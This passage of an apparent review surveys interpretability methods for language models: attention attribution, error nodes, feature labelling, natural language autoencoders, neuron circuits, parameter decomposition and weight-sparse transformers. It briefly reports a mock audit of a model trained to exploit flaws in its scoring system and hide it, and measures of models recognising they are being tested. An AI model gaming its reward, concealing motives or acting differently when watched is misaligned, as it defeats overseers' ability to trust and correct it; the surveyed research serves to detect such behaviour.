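They also need to know which heads carried each edge, which is hard with transcoders because an edge can pass through attention in every layer it crosses. At each layer, it can pass through any one head or bypass them all, so with 12 heads per layer, an edge across five layers has $13^5$, or about 370,000, possible routes. Kamath and colleagues therefore switched to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But without transcoders, attributions through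 the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt at hand. The alternatives that Kamath and colleagues tried, including transcoders for attention, accumulated so much error across layers that error nodes dominated the graphs.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of 3% to 10% of the heads. This changes which tokens those heads attend to but not what they copy from each token. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead.

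On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to the "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the context called for a choice. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this by suppressing those features on answer B and adding them to A or C. How the model computes the features remains unclear because error nodes obscure their inputs.

The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls the right colour and compares it with the one in the question. In both cases the decisive edges came from similar features on the word "banana", but different heads carried them. Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and others when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in these heads' queries flipped the answer from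 "Yes" to "No". A graph that left out the heads would show nearly the same inputs leading to opposite answers.

A position's score does not fully explain how much attention it receives, because that also depends on the scores at other positions. If there is only one other position, a position with a score of 3 receives 95% of the attention when the other score is 0, but only half when the other score is also 3. Kamath and colleagues can examine the scores at every position, but have no automatic way to find which other positions matter.

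### Replacing attention, or changing it

Some groups replace the attention layers too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, which replaces a layer's attention heads with many sparsely active units. Using Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model produced a clear graph of how the model repeats earlier text, but the model was too limited for much else. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since applied the approach to Qwen3-1.7B, a much larger model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes the resulting graphs, which list the query and key features that determined where each attention unit attended. These graphs explain more of the computation, but each new replacement layer is another surrogate that can hide steps or add false ones, so it must be tested against the original too.

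*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further until most of its attention connections have no effect. To account for 90% of the attribution, graphs of the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than graphs of ordinary GPT-2. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in ordinary GPT-2. But if the aim is to understand ordinary GPT-2, the sparse model is itself a surrogate, and the extra training may have changed how it works.

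Two methods analyse the original model's attention directly. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses a model's weights and its activations from a single run to find the signals behind each attention decision. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small groups of directions with a readable meaning in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, and calculates how much each contributes to an attention score. Neither method replaces the attention layers, which removes one way that an explanation could miss a mechanism.

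### What is in the error nodes?

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops at them. On most prompts this leaves gaps, but sometimes it hides nearly all of the mechanism. *Circuit Tracing* gives the example of a request for malware, written in scrambled spelling and capitals, that Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so tracing couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. The prompts safety researchers most need explained may often be unusual in this way.

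If a transcoder's errors were random noise, little would be lost. Most research on what such errors contain studies sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations instead of imitating a layer, so the results may not fully apply to transcoders. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested how much of the error a linear function of the original activation could predict. The predictable part suggests missing features that a larger dictionary could learn, and it shrank as dictionaries grew. The rest stayed mostly constant and could be noise or features that are not simple directions. A larger dictionary of the same kind is unlikely to remove either.

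Training on more relevant text also reduces the error. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained on clinical text had smaller errors on such text than general-purpose autoencoders did, and those errors contained less linearly predictable structure. Some of the general-purpose autoencoders' error was therefore medical content that an autoencoder can learn.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary study of Gemma 2 2B, gives the most direct evidence that errors matter to a computation. The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". In all but the last two layers, the researchers replaced the errors at the last word with their averages. The score fell to 0.13, where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with everything ablated. They then restored about 25 readable features in layers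 18 and 19 to their normal values, and the score rose to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the details.

So the errors in earlier layers seem to feed into interpretable features in later layers. The researchers' preferred explanation is that the errors contain half-finished versions of those features, which the model builds up over several layers. They also consider that the autoencoders may have missed some ordinary features, or that the errors may hold older, redundant versions of the same mechanism. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because restoring the later features would help no matter what the errors had contained. The researchers planned to test their explanation with a dictionary shared across layers, but couldn't train one that worked well enough.

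A sparse dictionary can merge a missing feature into one of its own features instead of leaving it in the error. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) analyses mathematically which features the best possible dictionary can leave out. Such a dictionary can leave a feature in the error if the feature varies widely while the dictionary's own features are off. But if it has a feature for "dog" and none for "labrador", it merges the "labrador" direction into the "dog" feature, because "labrador" is never present without "dog". This is arguably worse for someone reading the explanation, because an error node at least shows where something is missing.

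### Features that matter by being off

A mechanism can also work by keeping a feature inactive, but attribution graphs show only active features. For example, Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, we need to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but the graph omits those features because they are inactive.

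*Circuit Tracing* found the relevant inactive features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features active in at least one of the two. This works if the researcher already suspects which prompts to compare. Without such a guess, the researcher has tens of millions of inactive features to choose from on any prompt.

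## What is lost when surrogate features are put into words?

Describing a surrogate's features in words loses detail and sometimes misrepresents them, because people usually label a feature after looking only at text that activates it. A newer method trains a language model to describe activations and checks whether each activation can be rebuilt from its description. But a description can pass that check and still be wrong about what the activation does.

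### How researchers label a feature

To label a feature, researchers look at passages that strongly activate it, and usually at some that activate it weakly. *Circuit Tracing* also considers which output words the feature promotes and which other features it connects to. The easiest features to label are those that respond to or promote particular words. Features in the middle layers are often more abstract and take more work to label.

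A dictionary can have millions of features, so language models often write the labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source system for labeling sparse autoencoder features and introduces five new ways to score the labels. *Circuit Tracing* sometimes uses automated labels as a starting point, but reports that human labels were generally more reliable.

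A common way to score a label is to test how well it predicts where the feature will be active on other text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that this test can't distinguish what the feature responds to from something that merely accompanies it. In the earlier example, every French text came from a French website, so the labels "text in French" and "text from a French website" would score equally well, and the wrong one would fail only on different data. The test also covers only when the feature is active, not how it affects later layers.

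### Checking labels on every addition problem

Researchers can check a feature's label against every possible input when the inputs are small sums, which they can't do for ordinary text. *Circuit Tracing* ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with both numbers between 0 and 99, and plotted each feature's activation for every pair, which gives a complete description of the feature for these prompts.

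The plots showed that the researchers had made many mistakes when labelling the same features from ordinary text. For example, one feature detects a number ending in 6 being added to a number ending in 9. They had labelled it "the sum ends in 5" because of the text that followed in the passages that activated it.

Every problem that activates this feature fits the wrong label, "sum ends in 5", because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always gives a sum ending in 5. More activating examples would therefore never reveal the mistake. Finding it requires checking problems such as 7 + 8, which fit the label but do not activate the feature. If the feature needs the first number to end in 6 and the second in 9, it is active on 100 of the 10,000 problems, but 1,000 of them have a sum ending in 5.

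The wrong label also hides a step in the computation. Before the threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly adds up a contribution from each:

$$f(x,y) = u(x) + v(y) + c .$$

It follows that

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

If both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. So a feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The transcoder first needs features for particular pairs of digits, such as the one for 6 and 9. Labeling that feature "the sum ends in 5" wrongly implies that the surrogate gets from the digits to the sum in a single step.

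The researchers also struggled to distinguish features for approximate sums at different scales. Some features seemed to respond to only a few inputs, but those inputs may just have been common in the text. They expect labels to be much worse for subjects such as refusals, where dozens of features may differ only in degree.

### Features that are narrower than their labels

*Circuit Tracing* often uses labels such as "say 'during'" for features that promote a word. To test whether such a feature exists, the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but no feature was active on all twelve.

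Features also seemed to become narrower as the cross-layer transcoder grew, even though larger transcoders scored better on two automated measures of interpretability. Both can be true because a narrow feature may be easier to describe accurately but less likely to match the concept a reader cares about. A feature can also have gaps. If a dictionary has separate features for New York and Los Angeles, its "U.S. cities" feature may respond to every other U.S. city but not to those two, and a short label would omit the exception.

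To deal with narrow features, researchers group them by hand into supernodes. One graph shows how the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three of its features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. For this prompt, only the initial D matters, and all three promote the same later features, so the researchers treat them as one. Some groups are looser. In a graph about Michael Jordan's sport, one group includes a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan".

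Grouping features makes a graph readable, but a group's name omits the differences between its members. Grouping also makes it harder to study whether a mechanism generalizes, since different members may be active on different prompts. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They did not measure how coherent their own groups were, and left readers to judge.

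Interventions do little to check individual labels, because researchers usually change a whole group of features at once. If the output changes as expected, that supports the group's overall role but not each feature's label. The replacement and completeness scores don't check labels either, since they would be the same if every label were wrong. But *Circuit Tracing* counts the gap between labels and what features really represent as a major source of error, and calls its typical interpretations "much too coarse".

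### Turning an activation directly into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without a dictionary of features. Their method uses two modified copies of the original model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a few short passages describing it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes the average of

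$$\|h - R(z)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's text and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the FVU. It reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

This objective does not require the text to be readable or true. The text is readable mainly because of how training starts. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The researchers trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for text that led to a better reconstruction and penalized it for drifting too far from its initial way of writing.

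The first stage alone typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance, even though Opus wrote its descriptions without seeing any activations. So someone who saw only the text could write descriptions that achieve roughly half of the final score.

### What a good reconstruction shows

If an activation can be reconstructed well from its explanation, the text must carry much of the information in the activation. The text could, in principle, do this through a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

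An explanation can produce a good reconstruction and still contain false statements. The researchers compared explanations with the passages the model had read and found a substantial rate of false claims. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation mentioned a chronicle that was not in the passage. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

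Deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

Interventions provide better evidence. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the original model's activation. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

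The added vector may just have promoted words related to "mouse". A second test avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd answers more often than with a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so this is better evidence that the text had identified something the model used to choose. But the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

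The method also helped in a mock audit of a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement of the method, reports that an automated auditor without access to the training data found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights already contained knowledge of the motivation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a verbalizer could in principle infer things that the activation does not contain. The audit therefore doesn't show that everything in the tool's text came from the activation.

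### Identifying an activation without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, published in October 2026 by Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, argues that reconstruction tests the wrong property. Suppose an explanation says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the activation and may be enough to reconstruct it. The second explains what the activation does, but replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the reconstruction score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt vector.

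The argument follows from the loss, which depends on the text only through $R(z)$. Two texts that lead to the same vector get the same score, even if one is true and the other false. The results from deleting claims don't answer this objection, because all the deleted claims were about the input text and none were about what the model was doing with it.

Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation altered the model's behaviour, so one could object that the words must matter. Šekrst and Geld reply that they matter because they lead the reconstructor to a different activation. The researchers learned what that activation does by watching the original model's answers, not from the reconstruction score. Their reply is right, so the steering experiments support particular explanations without making the score a test of truth.

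The problem is most serious for claims that no one can check directly. According to Anthropic's announcement, explanations suggested that the model knew it was being tested in 26% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this measure generally fell when they made test prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But that state could represent artificial wording or a benchmark's format instead of a belief about being tested, and the measure would change in the same way.

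They contrast this with a version of the Dallas experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku also answered "Sacramento" after researchers swapped Texas features for California ones. The features belonged to a transcoder, but the answer came from the original model. If the transcoder had misrepresented the original model's computation, it would tend to predict effects that the original didn't show. The check therefore "keeps some independence from the substitute", though only some, because the researchers still manipulated the transcoder's features.

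Šekrst and Geld propose a similar check for text. A researcher would edit one clause of an explanation and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the score is no evidence for the clause, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If it does, the researcher can steer the original model with the difference between the two activations and check whether the model's behaviour fits the clause.

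They also want researchers to report identifying and explanatory claims separately, and to publish the error rate for claims that can be checked. They would treat that rate as the minimum error rate for claims about the model's processing. This is a sensible precaution, but no one has measured how the two rates compare.

### How far Anthropic trusts these tools

In May 2026, Anthropic said it reads these explanations for general themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them. The method also generated hundreds of tokens for every activation, which took too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training.

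By December, Anthropic was basing production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the urgency is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

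Missed warnings, like steps that a surrogate hides, are harder to notice than false alarms. In the audit experiments, descriptions from a natural language autoencoder trained on a later layer often mentioned the model's odd habits but never the motivation behind them.

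## Can one avoid a separate surrogate?

One can avoid training a separate surrogate, but every way of doing so has so far reintroduced a simplified model that needs much the same tests. Researchers have tried explaining the original model in terms of its own neurons, splitting its weights into parts that add up to the original weights, and training a model to be readable from the start. Each approach removes one source of error but leaves others.

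### Circuits made of the original's own neurons

Unlike a transcoder, a circuit made of the original model's neurons can't contain a unit that the model lacks. The usual objection is that each concept is spread over so many neurons that the circuit would be enormous.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests this objection on Llama 3.1 8B. The main task is to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The parents" or "The athlete that the managers". The researchers scored every neuron on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones, replaced the rest with their average values, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for a faithfulness score close to 1, which means the circuit kept nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of that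 preference. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same score.

Two choices made the circuits this small. The first was to use the neurons' own activations, which made circuits about 100 times smaller than in earlier work that used the MLP's output, where the contributions of all the neurons are mixed together. The second was to score with RelP, a method that takes gradients through a partly frozen copy of the model, much like the one behind Golden's matrices. Where two signals multiply, RelP halves the gradient, so each gets half the credit. In the earlier example, where $x_1 x_2 = 2 \times 3 = 6$, each input is credited with 3.

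The researchers still use a surrogate, the frozen copy, but only to choose neurons. They measure faithfulness on the original model, so an error in the frozen copy can make them miss an important neuron but can't make the circuit look more faithful than it is.

Avoiding a surrogate makes the explanation harder to read, because a list of 200 neurons doesn't show how they interact. When the researchers also pruned the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. These circuits contain only MLP neurons and, like attribution graphs, don't explain attention.

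The same trade-off appears in a version of the Dallas question. After the researchers excluded 12 neurons by hand, automatic tracing found 257 important ones. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". These match the groups that Anthropic found with transcoders in a different model. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group made it name the capitals of other states. This is good evidence about those 23 neurons, but nobody has explained the other 234. The labels are also imprecise: one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'".

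Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but that its weaker ones are harder. They also report that Ye and colleagues (2025) matched learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks by keeping only the neurons' strong activations. This approach may work better on newer models, because many use a mixture of experts, which gives them far more neurons but runs only some of them on each token. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, the best neuron for a common word pair actually responded to that pair in 20% of cases, compared with almost none in Gemma 3 4B. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of sparse neuron computation in another mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

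A neuron circuit is still a pruned version of the original network, and pruning can make a circuit look more faithful than it is. Suppose three neurons add 2, 3 and −3 to the score of the right answer. A circuit containing only the first neuron gets the full score of 2 and so looks perfect, even though ablating either of the other two alone would change the score by 3. A commenter on Jacob Drori's post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) suspects, but hasn't verified, that such cancellation affects recent work on neuron circuits. The commenter proposes ablating many different subsets of the neurons outside the circuit instead of always ablating all of them, an approach that comes from work on splitting up weights.

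### Splitting the weights into parts

A mechanism may be spread over many neurons or several layers, and one neuron may serve several mechanisms. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore looked for mechanisms in the weights themselves. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the network's weights as a sum of parts, each of which is a full set of weights. Training pushes the parts to meet three conditions:

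- Together they add up to the original's weights.
- On any one input, a few of them are enough to reproduce the original's output.
- Each part is simple, which means that it involves few layers and few directions.

The first condition is stricter than matching behaviour, since networks with different weights can behave identically. But it is easy to satisfy with the wrong parts. Take a layer that copies two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its weight matrix splits exactly in at least two ways:

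$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the first split, each part copies one number. In the second, one part handles the average of the two numbers and the other handles their difference. If only one number is nonzero at a time, the first split needs one part per input and the second needs both, so the second condition favors the first split. But if the two numbers are always equal in the data, as in the French example, their difference is always zero, so the second split needs only one part and training would favor it. Someone who explained the layer by that part alone would predict an output of (0, 0) for the input (1, −1), when the original layer outputs (1, −1). The exact sum guarantees that the full set of parts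 leaves nothing out, but not that the few parts in an explanation are the ones that matter on new inputs.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives a more extreme case. Each training input gets its own made-up simple part, which gives the right output on that input and is called important only there. One leftover part, equal to the original's weights minus all the other parts, is called important nowhere. The parts add up exactly to the original's weights, and using one part per input reproduces every output on the training inputs. But the result is a lookup table that one can build without looking inside the original.

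### How random ablations rule out a lookup table

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) excludes such solutions by using a stricter definition of an unimportant part. In the lookup table, the unimportant parts don't affect the output as long as all of them are switched off together. The new method requires that one can switch off any combination of them, fully or partly, without changing the output.

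To save memory, each part is a matrix $u_c v_c^\top$ that reads one direction and writes one direction. A small trained network estimates the importance $g_c(x)$ of part $c$ on input $x$, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each part by a random factor between $g_c(x)$ and 1:

$$W'(x) = \sum_c \big(g_c(x) + (1-g_c(x))\,r_c\big)\,u_c v_c^\top, \qquad r_c \text{ random between 0 and 1}.$$

Apart from constant factors and an auxiliary term, the loss for one layer is

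$$\Big\|W-\sum_c u_c v_c^\top\Big\|^2 + \beta_1\, D\big(f(x;W'),\,f(x;W)\big) + \beta_2 \sum_c g_c(x)^p .$$

The first term makes the parts add up to the original's weights $W$. The second penalizes any difference $D$ between the output with randomly weakened parts and the original's output. The third pushes the importance values towards zero, so the method labels as many parts as possible as unimportant.

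A lookup table does badly on the second term, because random amounts of the leftover part and of every other input's part would corrupt the output. The cancelling neurons from the earlier example would fail too, because a random draw usually weakens one more than the other. The method therefore has to count both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms in all their toy models, including two that the earlier method could hardly handle. That method worked only for a narrow range of settings, and each of its parts took as much memory as the whole network.

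### A small language model in 10,000 parts

A random draw will rarely hit the most damaging combination of parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore adds an adversary, which searches during training for the combination of unimportant parts whose removal does the most damage. The researchers applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices, including those in the attention layers, into about 10,000 parts that the model uses, plus a leftover for each matrix so that the pieces add up exactly to the original. On average, 205 parts mattered for each token.

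The table gives the model's prediction loss with different parts left in. The last column gives the share of its training that the original had completed when it had the same loss.

| What remains | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts, without the leftovers | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
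| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The parts sum exactly to the original network only when all of them are included, and the full set is as hard to understand as the original. People explain only the few parts that matter on a given input, but a model that runs only those parts performs noticeably worse. That smaller model is a surrogate, even though all its weights come from the original.

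The adversary also exposed a weakness. The KL divergence from the original was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to search for a damaging combination, 3.8 with 80 steps, and 40 with 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore change the output completely. The researchers don't think perfect robustness is desirable, because a strong enough adversary can combine many tiny side effects that never matter in practice. But they don't know how much robustness is enough, so it remains unclear whether explanations of single inputs will combine into a correct account of the whole model.

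A case study on closing brackets shows that a robust explanation can be much harder to read. The model had to complete "< u , v" with ">". A graph of only the 14 parts needed when everything else is switched off failed completely when the adversary chose what to ablate. For the similar prompt "< u", a graph that withstood the adversary had 162 parts. Even that graph records only how strongly the parts influenced each other, so one can't compute the model's output from it.

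The best evidence that some parts are real comes from editing one of them. This part was active almost only on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". The researchers changed its output direction to promote the letter "o", and the original model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They had predicted this effect from the part's role. However, they chose this task because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to it. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples also had the same effect, with less disturbance elsewhere.

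### Rudin's case for models that need no explanation

Both approaches so far start from a network that wasn't designed to be readable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use a readable model from the start for decisions in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare. An explanation that doesn't fully match the black box is sometimes wrong, and one that does makes the black box unnecessary. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no readable model is about as accurate.

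This is a strong argument in cases like the bank's loan decisions. If the small tree is nearly as accurate as the network, the bank can use the tree to make the decisions, and the explanation then describes the model the bank actually uses.

The usual reply is that readable models can't do what the most capable networks do. Even on Eshbaugh's insurance data, the network beat a linear model trained directly on the costs, and the gap is far larger for general language tasks. Rudin's rule permits a black box when no readable model performs nearly as well. For language models, the practical question is therefore how much capability one gives up by training for readability.

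### Transformers with almost no connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 paper by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, gives the clearest measurement. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. With so few connections per neuron, a model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

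They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

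The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, so this explanation predicts that the model will fail on long nested lists. The full, unpruned model did fail on them, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected mistake on new inputs is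 much better evidence for an explanation than a high score on the inputs used to find it.

The researchers chose circuits that looked simple, and interpreting each one by hand took about a day. They could only partly interpret a third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros save them little work. The team doesn't expect sparse models to ever match the most capable models. Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the clean circuits come "at a terrible cost", and calls having to train a special model a downside of the approach.

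### Pruning can still mislead

A readable model doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit, because researchers still find the circuit by pruning. Drori trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. He also found several ways the circuits misrepresented the models they came from.

In one test, pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that predicts "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one with over 95% accuracy, even though these continuations make no sense. A circuit for the sensible task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. So pruning can assemble a mechanism for a task that the model never learned. In another circuit, a head that attends strongly to the name in the original model attended equally to every word after pruning, and some nodes responded to different things than they had before.

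Drori also tested prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the prompts used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. He repeated the pruning 100 times from different random starts and kept the 77 circuits with a low enough loss. When both names had the same gender, many of these circuits got nearly every prompt wrong, although the original model got 81% right.

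These results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. Drori set ablated nodes to zero, while the OpenAI team set them to their average values. He thinks using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have needed about 100 nodes even to choose between "he" and "she".

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) instead studies single weights across all the training data, without first choosing a task. This matters because a component can do different jobs on different kinds of text.

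### Bridges back to an ordinary model

Sparse models are too expensive to replace ordinary ones, so the OpenAI team also tried using them to explain an ordinary, or dense, model. They trained a sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before every attention layer and every MLP. If $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ are the dense and sparse activations at point $i$, and $f_i$ and $g_i$ translate in the two directions, part of the loss is

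$$\sum_i \Big[\mathrm{error}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\,h_i^s\big) + \mathrm{error}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\,h_i^d\big)\Big].$$

The rest of the loss comes from ordinary text prediction and from hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. The final output of a hybrid run has to stay close to the dense model's. This is much stricter than what is required of a distilled student, which usually only has to match the teacher's outputs. But a four-layer model has 256 possible mixtures of dense and sparse layers, and training covers only those that switch once.

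The sparse model is now a surrogate, and the bridges play the role of the translation $\tau$ in an intervention test. The team tried two such interventions on one four-layer dense model, using a different bridged sparse model for each. In the first sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to resemble the one for a single mark, then used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second sparse model, they made a similar change to a signal for lines that end in a colon, which had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

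Both results suggest that the bridges found directions in the dense model that carry the right information. They don't show whether the dense model computes or uses that information through the same steps as the sparse model. The researchers also chose both signals by hand. To save computation, they suggest training a bridged sparse model only on text about one important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. Such a surrogate could help study that behaviour, but whether it matches the original on any other text would be untested.
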